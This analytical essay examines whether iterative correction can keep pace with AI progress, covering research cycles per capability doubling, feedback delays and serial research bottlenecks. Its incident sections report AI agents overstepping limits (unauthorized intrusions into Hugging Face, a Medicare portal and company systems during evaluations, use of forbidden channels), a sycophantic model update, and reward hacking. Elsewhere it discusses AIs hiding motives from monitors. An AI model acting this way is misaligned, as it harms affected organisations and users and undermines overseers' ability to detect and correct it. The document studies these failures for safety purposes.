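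Ord describes a 1985 version of this series by Ray Solomonoff, an AI pioneer. Solomonoff supposed that AIs would take over making computers faster. If the first doubling of computer speed took two years, the AIs would then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in half a year, and so on. Speed would become infinite after four years.

Ord does not expect a real process to get that far. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring what he calls the generation time close to zero. This is the time it takes to go once around the loop, from one AI system to the better one it helps build. Some loops take seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the software around it, but he expects these to run out of gains quickly unless the model itself changes. Better methods for the main training run take months to develop, and a new generation of chip-making machines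 takes decades. If the generation time stops falling and each loop improves capability by the same proportion, growth settles into a faster but steady exponential.

How well correction works depends on where the doubling time settles. If it stops falling at three months in the example, N stays at 2. If it stops falling at two weeks, N stays at about 0.3, and capability grows roughly tenfold during each research cycle.

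Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up recently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers an investigation of the company's internal work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic's correction cycles stayed the same length, it now completes only about half as many of them for the same gain in score. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) warns that the process could reinforce itself, with each model arriving sooner and leaving less time to check it before it helps build the next. A single doubling of pace is one step in the series above and doesn't show that another will follow.

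### What has to double?

The number of research cycles per doubling, N, depends heavily on the capability measure. A team with six-week cycles completes about three per doubling of the time horizon. Doubling is not meaningful for Epoch AI's index, because its zero point is arbitrary and twice the score does not mean twice the ability. Calculating N from the index anyway would give the same team more than a hundred cycles, since the index is at 166 points, rises by 14 a year, and would take about 12 years to double.

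Ord finds the same difficulty in chess. Programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But an Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially if we measure their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Their progress has a constant doubling time only when measured by those odds.

We can make a similar comparison with data from inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours doubled in seven months, from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. The ratio of successes to failures, or the odds of success, rose from 0.30 to 0.85, which implies a doubling every 4.6 months. With a six-week cycle, N is 5.1 by the first measure and 3.4 by the second. The success rate can double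 only once more, to 92 percent, because it cannot exceed 100 percent. It also varied widely by kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those in writing the code that runs finished models.

Naam uses such company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart exaggerates progress. He says the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, which have to be self-contained and easy to score. If Naam is right, developers have more rounds of correction per doubling of practical usefulness than the table suggests. But they may not have more rounds per doubling of every dangerous ability. Breaking into a computer system, for example,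 has a clear measure of success, so the faster benchmark trend may be a better guide to progress in that ability.

Even on METR's own scale, one doubling may not represent the same gain in capability as another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid doublings in the lower range would make N look small even though the systems had changed relatively little.

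The best measure for iterative alignment would predict when old fixes stop working. If the fix is a monitor that catches an agent hiding its actions, the relevant ability is hiding actions from that monitor, and its doubling time may have little to do with that of programming skill. Time horizons are a convenient substitute because METR has several years of data on them.

The doubling time also doesn't show how progress is divided among separate systems. Ord notes that a loop that doubles capability in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two. Similarly, a developer who doubles the time horizon every four months has the same doubling time as one who quadruples it every eight, so N is 2.9 for teams with six-week cycles at either developer. Researchers at the second developer can complete five rounds on one model before the next arrives, but the next one is four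 times as capable.

### What a cycle teaches

A large N helps only if researchers learn something from each round. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts that people in most technical fields succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. He argues that if this works for alignment, humanity probably survives AI anyway, so researchers who want to reduce the risk should focus on cases where it fails. He names sudden takeoff and deceptive AI as the familiar cases, then discusses more ordinary ones.

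In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. Some developers fix errors, but it is easier to stop the program from reporting them, and soon the dashboard shows few errors while customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same flaw. People rate a model's behavior, and training makes highly rated behavior more common, whether it is good or only looks good. For example, a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball, which made it look to a human observer as if it had grasped the ball. With this kind of training, more research cycles per doubling (a larger N) can make matters worse, because each cycle removes some of the visible faults and leaves the hidden ones.

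In other cases, nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The generator works perfectly in every test, and it never occurs to anyone to ask whether the design would also make a bomb. A hundred more tests of the generator would not raise the question. (He adds leaded gasoline, whose harm took decades to appear, as a case where the delay before anyone notices a failure defeats the loop.)

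Wentworth's deepest objection concerns goals that people cannot measure. In an example he borrows from Christiano, someone can learn by trial and error which arguments will persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because no quick result reveals the answer.

A simple model shows how much depends on the quality of each round. Suppose every round has the same independent chance p of finding and fixing a particular fault. After N rounds, the chance of having fixed it is

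1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 20 percent, two rounds give a 36 percent chance of success and five rounds give 67 percent. If p is 1 percent, because the tests rarely trigger the fault, five rounds give less than 5 percent. If the fault never shows up in tests, p is zero and no number of rounds will help. No finite number of rounds makes success certain unless p is 100 percent.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay made a similar point. Iterative design presumably finds a solution eventually, if one exists, but nobody can guarantee that it will do so within a fixed number of iterations, N. An extremely fast takeoff allows no iterations, and a slow, competitive one allows some but still imposes a deadline. The commenter therefore thought "irreversible catastrophe" a better name for the danger than "fast takeoff", and Wentworth agreed. The commenter also pointed out that the problem changes as AI systems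 become more capable, so researchers do not spend all N rounds on the same one. In the simple model, p might fall from one round to the next even as the researchers gain experience.

Another commenter objected to Wentworth's division of the future into worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails. The commenter argued that human feedback may fix some problems and hide others, and that there may be many intermediate worlds where somewhat more or better iteration decides the outcome. Wentworth replied that he considers such worlds too rare to matter, since companies will fix the faults their customers and engineers can easily see, even without help from alignment research. Increasing N from two rounds to five would seldom change the outcome if Wentworth is right, but often could if the commenter is.

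*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later reply to Wentworth, defends a modest version of the critic's view. The essay describes an AI of roughly human level that mostly accepts correction, with a very careful team studying it, and asks whether they could gradually make it safer. Its author puts the chance that a capability jump ruins the attempt at 25 percent, the chance that deception does so at 50 percent, and the chance that confusion about the goal does so at 70 percent. Treating these as independent gives a chance of success of

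0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11 percent.

The author offers the figures tentatively, but they help show where improvement would have to come from. Removing all danger from jumps would raise the chance of success only to 15 percent. To raise it much further, the team would need rounds that expose deception or clarify what it is trying to build.

The author expects an AI trained to accept correction to search its own thinking for schemes and report them. Wentworth answers that training can reward only the appearance of such a search, and that the search may be easier to fake than to carry out. More generally, he thinks that people who observe one thing as evidence about another usually misunderstand how the two are related, and may be as likely to revise their beliefs in the wrong direction as in the right one. This view seems too pessimistic for faults like jailbreaks, where testers can retry the trick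 and see whether it still works. It is more convincing for an AI's motives, because an AI that has stopped scheming and one that has learned to hide it could pass the same test.

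## Feedback latency: how long a mistake goes unnoticed

The number of research cycles per doubling, N, leaves out the time before somebody notices a failure, which may be months. With a six-week cycle and a four-month doubling, the best systems become 27 percent more capable between the discovery of a failure and its fix. If the failure goes unnoticed for ten weeks first, the total increase is 89 percent.

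The ten weeks in this example are the feedback latency, which is the time from a mistake until a reliable sign of it reaches people who can act. The correction delay is the feedback latency plus the cycle time.

### From failure to tested fix

A correction passes through six stages. For the chatbot that explains how to break into a car when the request is framed as fiction, they might look like this:

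1. The failure appears. On day 0, a user discovers the trick.
2. Somebody detects it. On day 20, a forum moderator sees people sharing it.
3. Somebody reports it. On day 25, the moderator's message reaches the developer's safety team.
4. Researchers diagnose it. By day 35, they know that the training data contained almost no disguised requests.
5. They fix it. By day 50, they have retrained the model.
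6. They test the fix. By day 60, they know that it works on new variations of the trick.

The feedback latency is 25 days, the cycle time is 35 days and the correction delay is 60 days.

Now suppose the developer has seven such teams instead of one, and every five days one of them starts on a new failure. The developer then finishes a fix every five days instead of every 35. Each fix still arrives 60 days after the failure appeared, because no team moves through the stages any faster.

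Higher throughput can make a delay more harmful. Suppose several teams use the same retraining method, and it has a side effect, such as making the model refuse requests for harmless crime fiction. Complaints take 25 days to reach the company, and in that time it finishes five more fixes with the same fault.

Parallel work helps detect rare failures. If a fault shows up in one conversation out of 10,000, a team that tests 100 conversations a day will wait 100 days on average to see it, while a team that tests 10,000 a day will wait one. But somebody still has to recognize the fault. And if a fault takes a month of use to develop, running more conversations in parallel doesn't shorten that month.

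### Four cases from 2025 and 2026

For a few incidents, AI companies have published enough dates to show how long it took to notice and correct a mistake. The fastest correction was to an update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. That night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, or 4 percent of a four-month doubling.

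OpenAI could act so quickly because a rollback doesn't require a diagnosis. On May 2, the company had only an early assessment of the cause. It thought several changes, each beneficial-looking alone, had together weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of them rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI was also still adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, so the rollback ended the harm before anyone had a tested fix.

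The five days also leave out an earlier warning. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impression and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

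Reporting failed more seriously before the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the start of the intrusion by OpenAI's agents to July 11, 2026. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. An alert at OpenAI prompted an investigation on July 19, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

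The feedback latency was nine days, counted from the intrusion. But OpenAI's timeline begins on May 12, when an agent first sent a message on a channel it was not supposed to use. In late May, an internal team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the messages or understand their significance. Their teams removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected service by July 8 and resumed the evaluations. Agents regained internet access the same day. The teams had fixed the outage without diagnosing the behavior that caused it.

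OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. It then paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this run restarted on August 28, after the company had set new safety and security requirements, while some smaller experiments remained on hold. The restart came 48 days after the intrusion began and 108 days after the first message.

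A restart shows that the company considered its new safeguards good enough to continue, but the models could still be as inclined to misbehave as before. OpenAI got more direct evidence by building a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the breach and planting tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, went after the targets in 56 percent of the tests when run without its usual safeguards. The newer GPT-6 Astra never did. This result covers the last stage of correction for one kind of failure, but a model could pass either because it has learned to stay within its task or because it recognizes this sort of trap.

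OpenAI has also tried to shorten the early stages. Automated monitors now read models' written reasoning as they work and page staff if something looks dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In May, by contrast, work continued after an unclear observation. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, so this is weaker evidence of how soon the monitors would catch an unfamiliar failure.

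Detection took much longer in Australia. OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, on June 19 Australian time (June 18 in the United States). Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI identified the activity in mid-August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face incident. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12.

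Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal, in a September 10 email to an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's security staff first read the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear of it until nine days after the email. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's investigation will also examine why its own systems failed to detect the intrusion.

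To correct this failure, OpenAI had to change how it restrained its agents, and the Australian agency had to secure its server. OpenAI could start by August 12 at the latest, but the agency could not start until September. A company can therefore be able to start its own repairs long before others can start theirs.

Anthropic's case has the longest latency of the four. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* gives the dates. During cybersecurity evaluations, three of Anthropic's models gained access to three organizations' real systems, with the earliest incident in April 2026. Anthropic began looking for such incidents on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It had found all three incidents by July 24, notified the organizations on July 27 and told the public on July 30. The review covered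 more than 141,000 evaluation runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

After another company reported a similar failure, Anthropic searched its own records and within two days found a failure it had missed for about three months. The records had been available the whole time, and computers could search them quickly, but nobody had a reason to look. A routine weekly search might have caught the failure months earlier, while more computing power would have saved a day at most.

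The table compares these intervals with a four-month doubling of METR's time horizon, or about 122 days. The intervals end at different milestones because the companies have not given comparable dates for a tested fix.

| Case | Failure begins | Developer recognizes it | Final milestone | Share of a doubling before recognition | Share by the final milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | April 27 (3 days) | Rollback complete, April 29 (5 days) | 2% | 4% |
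| Hugging Face, from the intrusion | July 11, 2026 | July 20 (9 days) | Largest training run restarts, August 28 (48 days) | 7% | 39% |
| Hugging Face, from the first message | May 12, 2026 | July 20 (69 days) | Largest training run restarts, August 28 (108 days) | 57% | 89% |
| Medicare portal | June 19, 2026 | By August 12 (54 days) | Email to the agency, September 10 (83 days) | 44% | 68% |
| Anthropic's evaluations | April 2026 | July 24 (85 to 114 days) | Public disclosure, July 30 (91 to 120 days) | 70–93% | 75–98% |

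In the Medicare and Anthropic cases, most of the elapsed time came before the developer knew anything was wrong, so cutting a team's cycle time from six weeks to one would have helped little.

These four incidents are not a representative sample. They became public because they were serious or embarrassing, so the sample omits the many small faults that developers catch within hours. It also omits failures that nobody has found yet, which may have the longest latencies. Three of the cases are also linked. Anthropic's search and the review that uncovered the Medicare access both followed from the Hugging Face breach, which Hugging Face itself had detected. If that breach had been harder to detect, all three might have stayed hidden for much longer.

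### How much delay can feedback tolerate?

Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by measuring it and reacting, gives an exact result for how delay affects correction in a very simple system. The result is only an analogy for AI alignment, but it shows why delay can make correction fail however hard people try.

Let x be the size of an error that grows at rate a if left alone, so that it doubles every (ln 2)/a. A controller sees the error only after a delay D and pushes back in proportion to what it sees, with strength k. The error then changes at the rate

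x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − D).

The workable values of k lie between two extremes. If k is smaller than a, the push is too weak to stop the growth. If k is too large, the controller keeps pushing after the error has disappeared and drives x past zero. It then reacts late and pushes back too hard again, so the swings get bigger.

At the upper limit, x swings back and forth without growing or shrinking. If the swing has frequency ω, the equation requires a = k·cos(ωD) and ω = k·sin(ωD). Dividing the second by the first gives

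tan(ωD) = ωD / (aD).

The tangent of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees is always larger than the angle itself, measured in radians. The equation therefore has a solution in this range only if aD is less than 1. As aD approaches 1, the upper limit on k falls to the lower limit, and once aD reaches 1, no value of k works. N. D. Hayes published the exact stability conditions for equations of this kind in 1950.

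Since a is (ln 2) divided by the doubling time, the condition aD < 1 means that

D < doubling time / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × doubling time.

| Delay in doubling times | Delay if the error doubles every four months | Workable strengths, as multiples of a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 month | 1 to 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 months | 1 to 3.9 |
| 1 | 4 months | 1 to 1.7 |
| 1.3 | 5.2 months | 1 to 1.2 |
| 1.44 or more | 5.8 months or more | none |

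The controller can succeed with a correction strength, k, that is far from the right value if the delay is one month, but k has to be almost exactly right if the delay is five months. Increasing k doesn't compensate for the delay, because it only causes larger swings.

With a four-month doubling time, the limit allows a correction delay of about 176 days. Every interval in the table of cases is shorter than that, although none is known to end with a tested fix. If the doubling time fell below 79 days, the limit would fall below 114 days, the upper end of the range for Anthropic's feedback latency. A mistake that went unnoticed for 114 days would then exceed the limit before anyone had begun a repair. METR's fastest estimate of the doubling time for recent models is 89 days.

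These figures depend on the equation's assumptions. The error is a single number that grows exponentially at a constant rate. The controller measures it accurately but late, and can push it in either direction with unlimited force and immediate effect. Nothing breaks while the error is large. AI failures differ in all these respects. For example, the danger from a flaw may grow faster or slower than a model's time horizon, and a company cannot take back private data that has already left a server. Keeping the delay below 1.44 doubling times therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but the tolerable delay probably still shrinks in proportion to the doubling time.

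The limit also applies only to a controller that reacts to old measurements as if they were current. One that also responds to how fast the error was growing can tolerate a delay of up to 2/a, or about 2.9 doubling times. A controller that knows the growth rate and remembers its own actions can do better still. It multiplies the old measurement by

2^(D / doubling time),

subtracts the effect of the corrections it has made since, and acts on the result. In theory, it can then stabilize the error despite any fixed delay.

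In practice, prediction magnifies mistakes. If the delay is three doubling times, the controller multiplies every measurement, and any inaccuracy in it, by eight. A wrong growth rate is worse. Suppose people learn of an error eight months late and assume it doubles every four months. They will prepare for an error four times as large as the one they measured, but if it actually doubles every two months, it is already sixteen times as large.

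Continuity therefore matters for a reason that has little to do with how much time people have. When progress is smooth, developers can use last year's trend to estimate fairly well what has changed since the last reliable measurement, and prepare for the systems they probably have now. Google DeepMind's plan to improve its detection of misuse before models become useful for cyberattacks relies on this kind of prediction. A jump in progress invalidates the forecast, and people have to wait for the signal again.

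### Quick signals, slow signals and none

Failures also differ in the kind of signal they give. Developers learn of a crashed program or a failed test within minutes. User complaints take hours or days to arrive, and a popular product generates many. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Shorter research cycles help most with failures that surface this quickly, because each round soon shows whether the last fix worked.

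But quick signals can be misleading, as users' approval of the sycophantic model was. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may enjoy an assistant's praise today and make worse decisions because of it next year.

Slow effects include emotional dependence on a chatbot, the loss of skills that people hand over to machines, and changes in what a society believes. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance in April 2025, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Even if it had been, a two-day trial could not have measured an effect that takes a year to appear. Testing a million people for a week reveals rare reactions but doesn't show what happens to one person after a year of daily use.

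If a chatbot's effect on its users takes a year to appear, AI systems that double in capability every four months will be eight times as capable by then. The model that caused the effect may also have been replaced. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than twelve months, so a user who changed over that period would have talked to several versions. Researchers would have to work out which of them caused the change, and their answer might not apply to the current model. They can look for early indicators, such as how often a chatbot agrees with users who are wrong, but first they need evidence that the indicator predicts the later harm, and the first study to test this must last as long as the harm takes to appear.

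Other failures go unnoticed by the people they affect. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organizations had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic could still discover them because it had kept records of what its models did. Without those records, it could have completed any number of research cycles between April and July, each improving its models, and still not have learned of the breaches.

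Developers can detect some silent failures by routinely searching logs, or by planting targets that only a misbehaving model would touch. These methods work for failures that leave a trace and that somebody has thought to look for. An AI that has learned to hide its motives may leave no trace.

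## Serial steps: which parts of alignment research can be sped up

Anthropic might have found its April breaches months earlier with a routine search of its logs. Other delays are harder to remove because they come from serial steps, which can't start until an earlier step has finished. Researchers can't test a retrained model until they have retrained it, and they can't plan an experiment around a result they don't have yet. If alignment requires a long chain of these steps, it will need calendar time, because hiring more researchers doesn't shorten the chain.

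### Soares's 25-year chunks

The alignment researcher Nate Soares made this argument in 2022 with a toy model. Suppose aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in separate five-year chunks, for example with 180 people working for five years. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of them sooner.

The four long chunks can run side by side, so 184 people who start today finish everything in 25 years, and 10,000 people would take just as long. If AGI is 26 years away, they finish a year before it arrives. But if somebody's research completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work and also brings AGI two years closer, AGI arrives after 24 years. The long chunks still need another year at that point, so completing the parallel work has made no difference.

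Soares was answering researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying that their work advances alignment even more. He thinks they use up scarce serial time to get parallel work that others could do later. He also doubts that people can catch up once there is a dangerous AI to study and the subject attracts more money and talent. He expects a handful of years to remain by then, if people are lucky.

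His belief in long chunks comes from the history of science. He finds it hard to imagine something like Einstein's general relativity without a researcher who spends years rebuilding the basic concepts. Fields often grow up around subtly bad concepts, he argues, until a new generation knows enough to see the problem and is young enough to try another approach. If alignment needs three such turnovers, five years will not be enough for any number of people. (He counts the study of how existing models behave as mostly parallel, since many people can make observations at once.)

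Soares has also argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large doesn't finish in about a quarter of the time, because strong newcomers tend to start their own research programs instead of speeding up existing ones. Even if he is right, extra programs can raise the chance that at least one succeeds. With ten programs that each have an independent 10 percent chance of success, that chance is 65 percent, although none of them finishes sooner. His claim also seems truer of people who found theoretical programs than of people who test chatbots for jailbreaks.

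Losing two years seems decisive in the toy model because the model assumes AGI is exactly 26 years away. The loss changes the outcome only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If AGI would have arrived sooner, the serial work would be too late anyway, and if later, the work would be finished in time despite the loss. Someone who considers every date from 5 to 45 years away equally likely would put the chance that the loss is fatal at 2/40, or 5 percent. That is a serious risk, but a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

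One reader of Soares's post objected that his examples come from mathematics and theoretical work, whereas engineers often make much faster progress when a country puts more people on a problem, as in wartime. A defender of Soares replied that nobody knows how to align a powerful AI even in principle, so there is no well-specified engineering problem to divide up yet. Another reader suggested that a rough "craft" of alignment might be enough for AI of about human ability, which could then help develop the craft for its successors, so people would not have to finish the 25-year theory themselves. A third doubted that anyone can allocate researchers so neatly, since parallel work may reveal which serial problem is worth 25 years.

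The 25 years also depend on human thinking speed. Adding researchers doesn't shorten a chain of thought, but an AI that did the same thinking ten times as fast would need only two and a half years, even if it worked alone. Soares's argument is therefore strongest for steps that are slow for reasons other than thinking speed, such as waiting for an experiment, and for ideas that AI cannot yet produce at any speed.

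### Epoch AI on the limits of parallel research

If AI automates research, the number of researchers could grow enormously. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) examines how much this would help. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, points out that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that write the same paper add only one paper to what is known. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

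His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Standard models of economic growth leave out this limit. They can account for each additional researcher contributing less than the one before, but enough researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast.

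Trammell therefore adds a ceiling, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers whatever helps people or AIs divide, carry out, coordinate and combine research, such as a good simulator or software that manages teams of AI agents. In simplified form,

effective research = the smaller of (available research effort, effort that the technology can absorb).

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and tools that can coordinate up to 5,000. Automation then raises the number of researchers to a million, while better tools raise that limit to 20,000. Effective research grows 20-fold, although the number of researchers has grown 1,000-fold.

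Researchers can't get around the ceiling by running every possible experiment at once. A model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many even to store. So researchers have to choose a few experiments and use the results to pick the next ones.

Each experiment also has what Trammell calls serial depth, because some of its computations have to wait for earlier ones. During training, for instance, a model's parameters are adjusted many times, and each adjustment starts from the result of the last. With more chips, researchers can run more experiments at once, but to shorten a single experiment they need better technology, such as faster chips.

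The other bottleneck is coordination. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and records. Trammell thinks this could cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies of today's AIs also share their blind spots. Trammell suggests Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

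His conclusions about an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI at an accelerating pace, depend on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling doesn't matter and the standard models' predictions stand.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
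- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell doesn't claim to know which case is the real one, and says that researchers have barely studied the question. He also names ways in which AI could speed up research without relying on numbers, such as better judgment about which experiments to run. His ceiling applies to alignment research too, so a million automated safety researchers might achieve little more than 20,000. (Capability researchers would have a ceiling as well, though not necessarily the same one.)

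To measure the ceiling, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and observing when extra agents mostly duplicate work. As another test, his underlying paper suggests checking whether past improvements to NanoGPT could have come in any order or only one after another.

Experiments with small groups of agents already show some of the difficulty of working in parallel. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three of four tasks, by 21 percent on one of them. They did no better on the fourth, nanochat-autoresearch, which is close to the test Trammell has in mind. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that shared their notes but still implemented the same two features twice within 13 minutes, because neither reliably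 knew what the other was about to try. The agents in *ResearchGym* (2026) did worse when they could run experiments in parallel, because they spent their time on coordination failures.

Better coordination can raise the ceiling. According to *AIRA_2* (2026), parallel agents that don't share results soon plateau at the level of a single processor. When agents could build on the best solutions found so far, performance improved predictably with the number of agents and the time they had. The groups were tiny compared with the populations Trammell writes about, so these results don't establish where the ceiling would be for a million agents.

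### What limits each part of a cycle

Soares and Trammell both discuss whole fields of research. A single round of correction also contains serial steps, and its parts are slow for different reasons.

| Part of the cycle | What limits its speed | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and coding | The speed of thought, and how much each idea depends on the last | Faster AI researchers, or more of them if the work divides well |
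| Training runs | Computations that have to follow one another | Faster chips, smaller models, shorter runs |
| Human review | The hours of people who can judge the work | More reviewers, clearer evidence, automated checks |
| Exposure to real users | The time an effect takes to develop in a person or a society | An early indicator that reliably predicts the effect |
| Institutional decisions | Meetings, approvals and unread messages | Rules that settle the decision in advance |

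AI can speed up the first part most directly. It can help with training by designing better chips or finding a small experiment that predicts the result of a large one, but neither is guaranteed to work. It can't make a year of daily chatbot use pass in a week.

Institutions can be as slow as experiments. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists approvals that biologists need for work with human subjects, pathogens and protected genetic data, and says they take many months. AI developers don't need most of these to retrain a model, but they still depend on other organizations. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went unread for almost 36 hours, and faster research at OpenAI would not have changed that. A standing rule can help, such as OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for dismissing severe alerts.

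The slow parts set a limit on what faster research can achieve. Take the six-week cycle from the earlier examples, and suppose it consists of four weeks of research followed by two weeks of training and review. If AI makes the research s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the cycle takes

4/s + 2 weeks.

If research is ten times as fast, a cycle takes 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 weeks. Faster research cannot shorten the cycle to less than two weeks. The table also gives N, the number of cycles per doubling, for a capability that doubles every four months.

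| Speed of research | Cycle time | Overall speed-up | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 6 weeks | 1 | 2.9 |
| 2 times | 4 weeks | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 10 times | 2.4 weeks | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| 100 times | 2.04 weeks | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Unlimited | 2 weeks | 3 | 8.7 |

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. *Digital Transformation of Enterprise Architecture* (Kale, 2019) gives the example of a program that can split 99 percent of its work among processors. On 100 processors it runs only about 50 times as fast, because the remaining 1 percent takes as long as before.

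The first tenfold speed-up in the example saves 3.6 weeks, but the second saves about two and a half days. After the first, cutting training and review from two weeks to one would help much more, shortening the cycle to 1.4 weeks.

In real research, people can move from the work that AI has taken over to the work that remains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives how far this can go. If L people work on research and AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited computing power cannot raise research capacity above

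L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

Here σ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. If σ is 0, extra work can't make up for missing work at all. AI that does 90 percent of the tasks then raises capacity at most tenfold, because the same people now concentrate on the remaining 10 percent. If σ is 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold.

Both limits are finite, but the limit in the six-week example is harsher because reassigned people can't always shorten a serial step. Ten reviewers can check ten fixes in the time one reviewer needs for one, but they can't make a training run end sooner. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, identifies three quantities to measure in any field: the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

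### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives some idea of how fast the research part can go. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, a stand-in for the problem of people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak teacher and the best the strong model could do. In five more days, the nine agents did a combined 800 hours of research and closed 97 percent of the gap.

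Anthropic had given each agent a different, vaguely worded starting point. Without these, the agents all quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. When Anthropic tried their most effective method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, there was no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea this way, so a better one might have worked, but this shows why a round of correction isn't over when a fix works on a small model.

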